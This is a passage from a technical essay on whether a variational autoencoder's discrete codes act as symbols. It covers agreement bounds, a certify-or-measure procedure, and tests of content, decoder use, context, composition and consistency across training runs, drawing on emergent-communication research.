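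For a worked example, take one of Hayashi's probabilistic PCA models, with agreement of 0.9016 and a variational gap of 0.088 nats. To find out whether agreement under exact inference could be 0.80, we compute

$$0.9016\log\frac{0.9016}{0.80}+0.0984\log\frac{0.0984}{0.20}=0.038 .$$

This is below 0.088, so the bound allows it. For 0.70 the result is 0.118, which is too large. Narrowing the search from both sides gives an interval from 0.7335 to 0.9815. A quicker but cruder rule limits the change in agreement to $\sqrt{\bar\Delta/2}$, which here is 0.21 in either direction.

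Agreement can change much less under exact inference than the bound allows. In the May audit of four small datasets, where Hayashi could compute exact posteriors on a grid, average agreement on digits fell from 0.700 to 0.673 under exact inference. The average gap was 0.246 nats, for which the bound allowed agreement anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.93. On two moons, the gap was only 0.0056 nats, and agreement was 0.522 either way. A tiny gap therefore shows only that better inference would not change the agreement much, and the agreement can still be close to chance.

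The gap also depends on the latent axes. A typical VAE encoder treats each latent dimension separately, so its blots can stretch along the axes but can't tilt. If the exact posterior in two dimensions is a tilted Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, the best untilted blot still has a gap of 0.83 nats. Rotating the axes to line up with the posterior removes that gap. When Hayashi rotated the axes in probabilistic PCA, the smallest possible gap for this kind of encoder rose from 0.000 to 0.474 nats and the interval became more than 0.55 wide, but agreement changed by less than 0.001. A wide interval may therefore reflect the choice of axes more than the codes.

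### Why the rate is usually too large

The bound for generation looks more practical, because everyone who trains a VAE can log the rate. The trouble is that the rate is the sum of two quantities:

$$\bar R=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q\,\|\,p)+I(x;z).$$

The rate is the sum of the divergence of the aggregate posterior from the prior and the information that latents carry about the input. Only the divergence belongs in the bound, because using the whole rate penalises a model for having informative latents.

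In the five MNIST models, the drop in agreement from 0.770 on encoded data to 0.525 under the prior corresponds to a binary divergence of 0.128 nats. The models' rates, which bound this divergence, were 27 to 28 nats, large enough to allow practically any agreement from 0 to 1.

Hayashi works out how small the bound must be to help. If the right-hand side is $B$ nats, the interval is at least $1-e^{-B}$ wide. For the interval to be no wider than 0.5, $B$ must be at most 0.693, and a $B$ of 0.693 is small enough only when agreement is 0 or 1. $B$ can be at most 0.207 when agreement is 0.77, and at most 0.144 when it is 0.5.

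We can improve on the raw rate by estimating the information term and subtracting it, but only up to a limit. If the audit uses $N$ examples, a latent can't carry more than $\log N$ nats about which example it came from. The divergence between the aggregate posterior and the prior must then be at least $\bar R-\log N$, which Hayashi calls the dataset floor. With 10,000 test images, $\log N$ is 9.21, so a rate above about 9.90 nats rules out an interval as narrow as 0.5, whatever estimator the researcher uses.

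The latents of six FashionMNIST models carried at least 9.20 of the possible 9.21 nats, which means that a draw almost always identified the individual image it came from. Ten codes can carry at most 2.30 nats. The decoder received about four times that much information, so we should be cautious about describing its input as a ten-symbol message.

Estimates of the divergence must also err toward overstating it. One shortcut is to divide the latent space into bins and compare the aggregate posterior with the prior bin by bin. Binning discards differences, so it can only understate the divergence, and the resulting interval may be too narrow. Hayashi tried this on 20 models with two latent dimensions. All 20 intervals were narrow enough to pass, and all happened to contain the right answer, although the method didn't guarantee that. Another shortcut, replacing the aggregate posterior with a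 single Gaussian, produced narrow intervals in 30 test conditions, and none of them contained the right answer.

### Certify or measure

Hayashi combines these results in a procedure called Certify-or-Measure, for finding out what agreement would be under the prior.

1. Fix both code maps, the widest interval you would accept (0.5 in the experiments) and the acceptable chance of error.
2. Estimate agreement on encoded data, with a margin for sampling error.
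3. Compute the interval from a value that is known to be at least as large as the divergence between the aggregate posterior and the prior.
4. If the interval is narrow enough, report it as a certificate.
5. Otherwise, draw latents from the prior, look up both codes and report the measured agreement.

Measuring with 20,000 draws gives a margin of about 0.01 and takes only 20,000 decoder runs. A certificate may be 50 times as wide as the whole margin on one side. The best reason to use the theory anyway is that it lets you tell in advance when a certificate is impossible, but for a trained VAE I would go straight to step 5.

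The largest test covered 240 VAEs on four image datasets. The dataset floor ruled out certificates for 66 of them in advance, and none of the 66 received one. This tests the software more than the theory, since the theorem makes any other result impossible, and Hayashi had said beforehand that a violation would count as a bug.

Of the other 174 models, 131 received certificates, but agreement was 0.24 or lower in 129 of them, and the median across all 131 was 0.064. Hayashi's summary is that the procedure "certifies broken codebooks, not working ones". Most of the certified models had low divergence because the divergence term was weighted heavily, which also left their codes with almost no information about the class of an image. No model trained with the ordinary weight of 1 received a certificate.

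The choice of map can also change whether a model receives a certificate. In an earlier test, one of six SVHN models received one, with an interval from 0 to 0.491 for agreement under the prior. When Hayashi refitted that model's encoder map to draws, agreement on encoded data rose from 2% to 30%, the width of the interval grew to 0.773, and the same network no longer qualified.

The variational gap gave much better results, though only on probabilistic PCA, where the exact likelihood is available. Hayashi tested 75 settings (five latent sizes, five data splits and three code maps) with two kinds of encoder, one a small nonlinear network and the other linear.

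| Latent dimensions | Gap, nonlinear encoder (nats) | Interval width, nonlinear encoder | Gap, linear encoder (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.040–0.047 | 0.11–0.25 | 2.62–2.65 |
| 5 | 0.064–0.088 | 0.18–0.34 | 4.59–4.63 |
| 10 | 0.077–0.096 | 0.23–0.34 | 6.85–6.93 |
| 20 | 0.117–0.165 | 0.30–0.43 | 10.84–10.99 |
| 32 | 0.148–0.230 | 0.36–0.49 | 17.49–18.08 |

The nonlinear encoder received a certificate in all 75 settings, and the linear encoder received none. For the nonlinear encoder, agreement ranged from 0.76 to 0.97, and every interval contained the exact answer. These certificates cover high agreement, but counting an interval up to 0.49 wide as a success is lenient. Hayashi originally set a stricter standard for this suite of experiments, which included a gap of at most 0.05 nats and a lower limit on agreement of at least 0.80. None of the five splits with ten latent dimensions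 met it.

Extending this success to ordinary VAEs is hard. The bound requires a value for the gap that is not an underestimate, but the usual way of estimating a VAE's likelihood gives too low a value for both the likelihood and the gap. For the MNIST model in the May paper, even that underestimate was 10.8 nats, far too large to give a useful interval. In probabilistic PCA the gap is known, but so is the exact posterior, so a researcher can sample from it and measure the agreement directly.

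A certificate, where one exists, limits how much an agreement figure would change if the latents came from exact posteriors or from the prior. It does not show whether the codes are symbols. In the second of the two grid VAEs, the gap is zero, so the bound certifies an agreement of zero even though the codes identify every drawing perfectly. The 75 certificates at high agreement all come from probabilistic PCA, whose decoder is linear, so its output cannot jump at a border.

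## Testing whether the codes carry content and do symbolic work

Agreement between a VAE's encoder and decoder partitions needs an explanation if it is well above chance, survives refitting, and exceeds what the same procedure finds on data without kinds. Emergent symbols are one possible explanation. To test it, a researcher has to find out whether the codes track anything in the drawings, whether the decoder relies on them, whether they keep their meaning when the context changes, and whether a different decoder could learn to use them.

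Researchers on emergent communication have faced similar questions because they also study pairs of networks that seem to communicate successfully. Several of their experiments date from 2018 and 2019 and used networks that are tiny by 2026 standards, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does in current models.

### Content

Two networks can come to represent images almost identically without capturing what the images show. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found this in a game that Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues introduced in 2017. A sender network sees two photographs of different kinds of object, such as a beaver and a bayonet, one of which is the target. A receiver network sees the same photographs in random order, gets one of 100 symbols from the sender, and guesses which photograph is the target. Both networks get a reward when the guess is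 right. The photographs covered 463 kinds of object, and Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated the training from 100 random starts.

To compare the two networks, they computed how similar each network's internal vectors were for every pair of test photographs and correlated the two lists of similarities. A score of 1 means both networks rank the pairs in the same order. In the 96 runs that learned the game, sender and receiver scored 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input, which consisted of vectors from an image classifier trained to recognise objects. For instance, two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input and 0.94 in the sender.

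A harder version of the game gave the receiver different photographs of the same two kinds of object, so the networks could not rely on details of one picture. The networks learned this version in only 19 of the 100 runs. In those runs, sender and receiver scored 0.90 with each other and about 0.4 with the input.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested the networks on pairs of random noise images, which contain no objects. Networks trained on the original game still found the target 95% of the time, and those trained on the harder version found it 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The symbols therefore did not have to convey the kind of object for the networks to succeed.

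The symbols may have conveyed a comparison, such as which of the two images is brighter. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped which noise image was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. But a sender that labelled each image separately, with 100 equally common symbols, would also give two images different symbols 99% of the time, so this figure alone is weak evidence of a comparison. The stronger evidence is that Bouchacourt and Baroni saw the same patterns with vocabularies as small as two symbols. If the sender labelled each image separately with only two symbols, both images would share a symbol at least half the time, so the receiver could be right at most 75% of the time.

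This result has limited implications for a VAE. The scores compare similarities between vectors, not labels from two partitions. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that studies using a fixed, pre-trained vision network can show how a language relates to the input, but not how it relates to the agents' own perception. Most importantly, the receiver only had to tell two images apart, whereas a VAE's decoder has to reproduce the image. The experiment therefore shows that a researcher cannot infer content from how well two networks match, but it does not predict that a VAE's codes will lack content.

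The obvious test is to measure how much information the codes give about shape, on drawings that were not used to fit the maps. Codes that fail might still track slant or thickness, so a failure rules out only information about shape.

A researcher can also use the noise test by encoding images of random noise, drawing latents from their blots and measuring agreement. If agreement is about as high on noise as on drawings, then agreement does not depend on the shapes in the drawings. A decoder that preserves distances would give this result, because its agreement is 1 for any set of latents. Lower agreement on noise is harder to interpret, because the latents may fall in regions not covered in training.

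### Consistency of meaning

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proposed a test of content that does not need a named property. They call a set of messages semantically consistent if two inputs that get the same message are, on average, more alike than two inputs chosen at random. If $X$ is the input and $S(X)$ is the message that the sender gives it, this amounts to

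$$\mathbb{E}_m\big[\mathrm{Var}(X\mid S(X)=m)\big]<\mathrm{Var}(X).$$

The left side is the average variance among inputs that share a message, and the right side is the variance among all inputs. For a VAE, we can use the encoder's code in place of the message.

Ben Zion and colleagues used the definition to compare two training tasks. In a reconstruction game, the receiver must reproduce the input from the message alone. Its best output is the average of all the inputs that get that message, so the remaining error is the variance among inputs that share a message. Minimising that error is the same problem as k-means clustering, and every optimal solution is semantically consistent, provided that the receiver can compute any function and the sender can produce at least one consistent scheme.

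In a discrimination game, the receiver has to pick the input out of a set of candidates, as in Bouchacourt and Baroni's experiment. With two candidates, the sender's best possible result depends only on

$$\sum_m P(m)^2,$$

which is the chance that two random inputs share a message. Nothing in this sum refers to what the inputs look like. If a sender assigned 100 messages to photographs at random, and the receiver had learned the assignment, the receiver would have to guess only 1% of the time. A pair of networks can therefore play this game as well as possible with messages that have no consistent meaning.

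The experiments partly support this. Ben Zion and colleagues trained networks on both tasks, with messages of four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, and measured the variance within messages. For comparison, they shuffled the messages among the images, keeping the number of images per message the same. This baseline is necessary because a message used for only one image always has zero variance.

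| Images | Training task | Variance within messages | After shuffling | Ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST digits | Reconstruction | 372 | 1,030 | 36% |
| MNIST digits | Discrimination | 1,226 | 1,785 | 69% |
| Coloured shapes | Reconstruction | 1,334 | 2,555 | 52% |
| Coloured shapes | Discrimination | 2,280 | 2,794 | 82% |

Networks trained to discriminate produced less consistent messages than networks trained to reconstruct, but their messages were still more consistent than chance. The theorem shows only that the discrimination task allows inconsistent messages, not that training will produce them. Success at the task was a poor guide to consistency. On the coloured shapes, networks trained to discriminate picked the right image out of 41 candidates 62% of the time, compared with 32% for networks trained to reconstruct.

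A VAE is trained to reconstruct, so we should expect its codes to be consistent, and passing this test is not very informative. Even a smooth latent space passes easily. In the series of drawings that changes evenly from a circle to a square, we can describe each drawing by a position between 0 and 1. The variance of the positions is 1/12. Within each of ten equal bins, the variance is 1/1200, so the codes account for 99% of the variance although the series has no breaks. In the shuffled VAE, where each drawing is paired with another drawing's blot, the codes account for almost none of the variance. The test can therefore distinguish codes with content from codes without it, but not discrete units from bins in a continuous range.

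The result also depends on how we measure the difference between inputs. Ben Zion and colleagues assume that inputs closer together are more similar in meaning, but acknowledge that this is doubtful for raw pixels. Moving a circle sideways can change more pixels than replacing it with a square. They suggest comparing vectors from a pre-trained network instead. That would probably help, but the comparison would then depend on the categories that network had learned.

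They also propose a stricter condition, spatial meaningfulness, which requires similar messages to go with similar inputs too. This seems a poor condition for symbols, since words as similar as "cat" and "car" can have unrelated meanings. Neighbouring bins in a smooth latent space usually decode to similar drawings, so a VAE could meet the condition just because its latent space is continuous.

### Use

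A signal can carry information without affecting the agent that receives it. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent chose an action and could send messages. In one scenario, an agent's messages carried information about its next action but did not affect the other agent. The correlation between message and action was a by-product of the task and the network's architecture.

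Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, in which messages depend on what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what the receiver does. Most of the measures they surveyed tested only signalling. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) likewise notes that informative signals do not guarantee communication, because the receiver may ignore them.

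Their own measure, the causal influence of communication, tests listening by changing the message while everything else in the game stays the same. A simplified version of their example shows why it matters whether influence is measured within each game or across pooled games. Suppose an agent always announces its action truthfully. In half of the games, the best reply to announcement 1 is action A and the best reply to announcement 2 is action B, and in the other half it is the reverse. Within each game, a good listener's reply depends entirely on the announcement, which carries 1 bit about the reply. But if we pool all the games, each action follows each announcement half the time, and the measured influence is zero.

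A VAE's decoder passes the basic test of positive listening unless the model has collapsed, because changing the latent changes the output. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand" even between agents. It is weaker still for a VAE, since the decoder receives the latent and not the code. One of the checks for collapse that Hayashi recommends is the decoder's average sensitivity to the latent, but this average doesn't show where the output changes. If the decoder's behavior reflects the codes, the output should change little within a cell and a lot at its border.

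We can test this by moving latents.

1. Draw a latent from a drawing's blot and move it a fixed distance in a random direction.
2. Discard the step if it ends where encoded drawings rarely lie, because the decoder's output there may be arbitrary.
3. Decode both ends of the step and record the size of the difference, $D$.
4. Compare steps that cross one of the encoder's borders with steps that stay inside a cell.

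The result is a ratio,

$$J=\frac{\mathbb{E}[D\mid\text{the step crosses a border}]}{\mathbb{E}[D\mid\text{the step stays in its cell}]}.$$

If wide gaps separate the clusters, the steps must be long enough to span a gap, and steps inside cells must be equally long. The test should also measure each difference before averaging. If crossing a border adds a crossbar to some sevens and removes it from others, the average image could be the same on both sides, much like the pooled games.

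Suppose the latents fill a line from 0 to 1 and the decoder's output is $z^2$. With ten equal bins, agreement was about 96.5%. If we move latents 0.05 to the right, the output changes by 0.05 on average, both for steps that cross a border and for steps that don't, so $J$ is exactly 1. Now suppose there are two codes with a border at 0.5, and the output is $1/(1+e^{-40(z-0.5)})$, which is almost flat except near the border. A step from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the output by 0.76, and a step from 0.2 to 0.3 changes it by 0.0003. Latents in the same cell now give nearly the same output, except for those close to the border.

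A ratio above 1 can occur without discrete units. If the output is $z^2$ and the only border is at 0.8, steps of 0.1 to the right change the output by 0.16 on average when they cross the border and by 0.0925 when they don't. The ratio is 1.7 because the border lies where the decoder is steep. We can detect this by adding sham borders near the real one. Steps that cross sham borders at 0.7 and 0.85 change the output by 0.14 and 0.17 on average, so the change at 0.8 fits a smooth increase. With the sharply changing decoder, steps across a sham border well inside a cell would show almost no change.

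The way we measure the output must not add a jump of its own. If we decode the latents and use a classifier to label each drawing a circle or a square, the label will switch at some point even when the drawings change evenly. We should instead compare the images themselves, or measure a continuous property such as the sharpness of the corners.

The same intervention can help where the two maps disagree. If the decoder's output jumps at the border on the decoder's map, and the encoder's border lies just to one side, the encoder's map probably marks a real division in slightly the wrong place. If the output doesn't jump at either border, neither map marks a division that the decoder uses.

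Replacing each latent with the centre of its cell also tests whether the decoder uses the codes, but the test is easy to pass when the bins are fine. With ten bins on the evenly filled line, a decoder that copies its input would keep 99% of the variation. The test is much more convincing when there are few codes and the results are better than with borders placed elsewhere.

If $J$ is close to 1, or no higher than at sham borders, the codes are bins, however much information they carry. If $J$ is far above both 1 and its value at sham borders, the decoder treats the cells as units. The result can differ between properties. For example, a drawing might jump from a circle to a triangle at a border while its size varies smoothly everywhere. The units then concern shape, and the rest of the latent is continuous.

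It also helps to look at what the decoder produces from each code. In *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020), the listener's choices depended strongly on the messages, and decoding its internal state after different messages produced pictures of different places in its environment. Such pictures suggest what a code might mean, but the intervention is better evidence that the code matters. Recent experiments on language models by Yang and colleagues and by McCoy and colleagues set a higher standard, because the researchers predicted which answer a change would produce.

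### Context and composition

Some codes have a stable effect only in one context. In *Discrete Autoencoders for Sequence Models*, Kaiser and Bengio (2018) built an autoencoder that compresses text into a short series of codes from a vocabulary of 65,536. To find out what the codes meant, they chose four at random, decoded them into a sentence, changed one code and decoded again.

Kaiser and Bengio concluded that the meaning of a code can depend on the codes before it. They used a model that replaced every 32 characters with one code. The original sentence was about goods and the environmental policy of the European Union's member states. When they replaced its third code with a copy of the second, the new sentence repeated "EUR 50.00 per night". The second code seemed to stand for that phrase in the new sentence, but the original sentence had the same code and contained nothing about prices.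 When the second code had other codes around it, the sentence was about bedrooms and suites.

Another version of the model gave steadier results. Each of its codes came from exactly eight characters, with no access to the surrounding text. When Kaiser and Bengio repeated one code in three different sentences, the decoder produced "gallery" each time. Other codes produced "climate" and "itself". One exception was a code that seemed to mean "threat" preceded by a word that varied with the context.

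These are only a few samples, and the architecture explains much of what they show. Kaiser and Bengio point out that the stable words were all seven characters long, which leaves room for one space in a block of eight. The designers had therefore determined that there would be codes and how much text each would cover. About 35% of the steadier codes' bits helped predict the text, compared with 59% in the other model, though the two models also compressed the text by different amounts.

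Hayashi proposes a way of measuring dependence on context when codes come in a series:

$$I\big(C^{\text{enc}}_{t-\ell};\,C^{\text{dec}}_{t}\mid C^{\text{enc}}_{t}\big),\qquad \ell\ge 1.$$

This measure is the information that an earlier encoder code gives about the present decoder code beyond what the present encoder code gives. It is zero if the earlier code makes no difference. Hayashi has not applied it to data. Because it compares only labels, it could miss changes in the decoder's output within one label. Swapping codes and looking at the output, as Kaiser and Bengio did, is more direct.

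A code can be a symbol even if its effect depends on context. The digit 3 stands for thirty in 35 and three hundred in 350, and people have no trouble with it because a rule determines its value. Context dependence is a problem when no rule lets us predict a code's effect in a new context.

An ordinary VAE with one code per drawing has no neighbouring codes, but the rest of the latent serves as context. We can take drawings of circles in many sizes and stroke thicknesses and move each latent from the circles' cell to the squares' cell. If the result is always a square with the original drawing's size and thickness, the change of code has a stable effect. If the result is sometimes a square and sometimes a thick circle, the effect depends on the rest of the latent.

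Composition requires several codes per input. In the survey by Bailey and colleagues, the two most common measures of composition are topographic similarity, which is the correlation between distances among inputs and distances among messages, and systematic generalisation, which is success on new combinations of familiar parts. Topographic similarity reveals little if each drawing has one label, because two labels are either the same or different. Bailey and colleagues conclude that agents develop compositional languages only if their vocabulary is smaller than the number of meanings they need to express. A VAE whose researcher allows nine codes for nine combinations of shapes does not meet this condition, and neither does one whose decoder receives a continuous latent.

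The best way to test composition is to leave some combinations out of training. If each drawing shows two shapes side by side, we could train on every pair except a triangle on the left with a circle on the right, then check whether the model represents that drawing with the usual code for each part.

A recent benchmark, *Math Takes Two* (Cooper and Cooper, 2026), shows how hard such results are to interpret. Two agents must develop a way to communicate about quantities. The speaker sees an image of objects, singly or in a grid, and sends a message of up to eight characters from an eight-character alphabet. The listener uses the message to choose among candidate images. After an initial period of free communication, the agents answer 100 practice questions with feedback and 100 test questions without it. Both sets of questions introduce new objects and larger numbers. The rules exclude models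 trained on human language or mathematics, because the aim is to test whether agents can develop a number system from scratch.

Cooper and Cooper tested ten pairs of people and several small models, most of them autoencoders with a built-in set of discrete symbols. People answered 87% of the test questions correctly and the best model 72%, while guessing among the four images would give 25%. On questions with new objects, people scored 84% and the model 56%. On questions with new numbers, people scored 73% and the model 69%. When both were new, people scored 69% and the same model 38%. But all the published scores in that last category are multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests that it had only 13 questions. Another version of the model scored 62% there, which would be one fewer correct answer than people gave.

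The models therefore handled some novelty, but this is weak evidence of composition. Cooper and Cooper acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't test composition directly, and that a model might score well by comparing images pixel by pixel, without any reusable symbols. To show that a code is combinatorial, a researcher would also need to change one part of it and check that the other parts keep their meaning.

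### A new partner

An encoder and decoder that train together may develop a code that works only for them. Bouchacourt and Baroni compare their networks to two people in conversation who settle on a "conceptual pact", a way of describing things that suits them both. Such a code can be excellent for the pair that developed it, but a list of what its symbols mean would be useless for any other model.

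One test is to freeze the encoder and train a new decoder from a different random start. We build the new decoder's map from its own outputs, pair its labels with the encoder's, and compare the two maps. If agreement falls sharply, the original match depended on peculiarities of the original decoder. If agreement stays high, the match comes from the encoder and the data, though the encoder's smoothness alone could still explain it, since every decoder trained on a smooth encoder has to learn roughly the same inverse.

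A harder test is to give the new decoder only the codes. It could then learn to draw an average circle from code 1 and an average triangle from code 2, and the quality of its drawings would show how much a new decoder can learn from the codes alone. In emergent communication, replacing the receiver also changes the language. Bailey and colleagues report that periodically resetting the receiver during training makes languages more compositional, perhaps because the sender then has to use a language that a new receiver can learn quickly. Ordinary VAE training never replaces the decoder, so it puts no such pressure on the encoder.

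The most demanding check is to train a second encoder and decoder from scratch. The two latent spaces have no common axes, so we can't pass latents from one model to the other. But we can give both models the same drawings, look up each drawing's code on each encoder's map, and pair the two codes.

This test can reveal bins that measuring agreement between encoder and decoder can miss. Suppose the drawings change evenly from a circle to a square, and each VAE has two codes. The first VAE spaces the drawings evenly along its latent line, and k-means puts the border at 0.5. The second VAE places the drawing at position $s$ in the series at latent value $s^2$, and k-means puts the border at 0.41, which corresponds to the drawing at $s = 0.64$. Both decoders invert their encoders perfectly. Agreement between encoder and decoder is 100% in the first model and about 96% in the second, but the two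 models give the same code to only 86% of the drawings. If the drawings formed two groups with a wide gap between them, both borders would fall in the gap and the models would give the same code to every drawing.

Hayashi defines a version of this measure that uses latents instead of drawings. In its simplest form it is

$$A_{\text{cross}}=\Pr_{z\sim\bar q_1}\big[\Pi(c_1(z))=c_2(Rz)\big],$$

where $R$ translates latents of the first model into latents of the second, and $\Pi$ pairs their codes. In Hayashi's proposed experiment, $R$ would come from a set of drawings that both VAEs have encoded. A very flexible translation could bend one partition to fit the other, so a researcher should fit $R$ on some drawings and measure agreement on the rest.

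If two runs match, the units probably come from the data or the training method rather than from a convention specific to one pair of networks. Two smooth models with similar geometry could also match, so a match is most informative when the decoder's output also jumps at the borders. If the runs don't match, the codes may still be symbols for one pair of networks, just as a language invented by twins is still a language, but the result would not show that VAEs in general represent shapes this way.

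### Whether the tests ask too much

Few symbols would pass all these tests. Chess pieces would fail the test of content, and traffic lights would fail the test of composition. So failing one test doesn't refute every claim about symbols. A model can still have signals if it fails the test of composition, and reliable types if it fails the test of content.

The defender could also say that Bouchacourt and Baroni's networks did have meaningful symbols, but not for human concepts. A symbol for "the brighter of the two" still counts if both networks use it consistently. This reply also seems right. The noise images show that the symbols did not name objects such as beavers and bayonets, but that result is compatible with the claim that the networks had some convention.

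Unlike the other tests, the use test bears on even the weakest claim, that the codes are types the decoder recognises. If a model fails it, a defender could still call the codes informative, but that would not make them symbols, since the marks on a ruler are informative too.

### A verdict on agreement of 0.93

In the earlier table of 1,000 draws, a VAE with three codes had an agreement of 0.93, a kappa of 0.89 and a code rate of 0.79 nats out of a possible 1.10. Suppose the drawings are circles, triangles and squares, and the result passed the statistical checks. The other tests then determine what the team can claim.

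| Content | Use | Second run | Strongest justified claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | The two maps divide the latents in nearly the same way |
| Pass | Fail | Pass or fail | The codes are a useful summary of a continuous latent space |
| Fail | Pass | Pass or fail | The decoder treats the cells as units, but they don't stand for shapes |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | This encoder and decoder share discrete signals for shape |
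| Pass | Pass | Pass | Training on these drawings repeatedly produces discrete signals for shape |

A claim about combinatorial symbols would require the last row and the tests of composition as well.

Suppose the team finds that the code matches the shape for 95% of new drawings. Crossing a border changes the output 12 times as much as an equal step within a cell, while sham borders give a ratio of about 1. Moving a latent from one cell to another changes the shape at every size and thickness, and size and thickness vary smoothly throughout. A second VAE groups 94% of the drawings the same way. The team could then write, "The VAE represents shape by three discrete signals that its decoder uses, and a second training run produced nearly the same three." Most people would accept these signals as a modest kind of symbol.

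The team should not claim that the network invented the three categories, because the drawings already came in three shapes. They also shouldn't call the codes a language, because each drawing has only one code. If crossing a border changed the output no more than any other step, and all other results stayed the same, agreement would still be 0.93, but the team would have only a reliable way of sorting latents into three bins.
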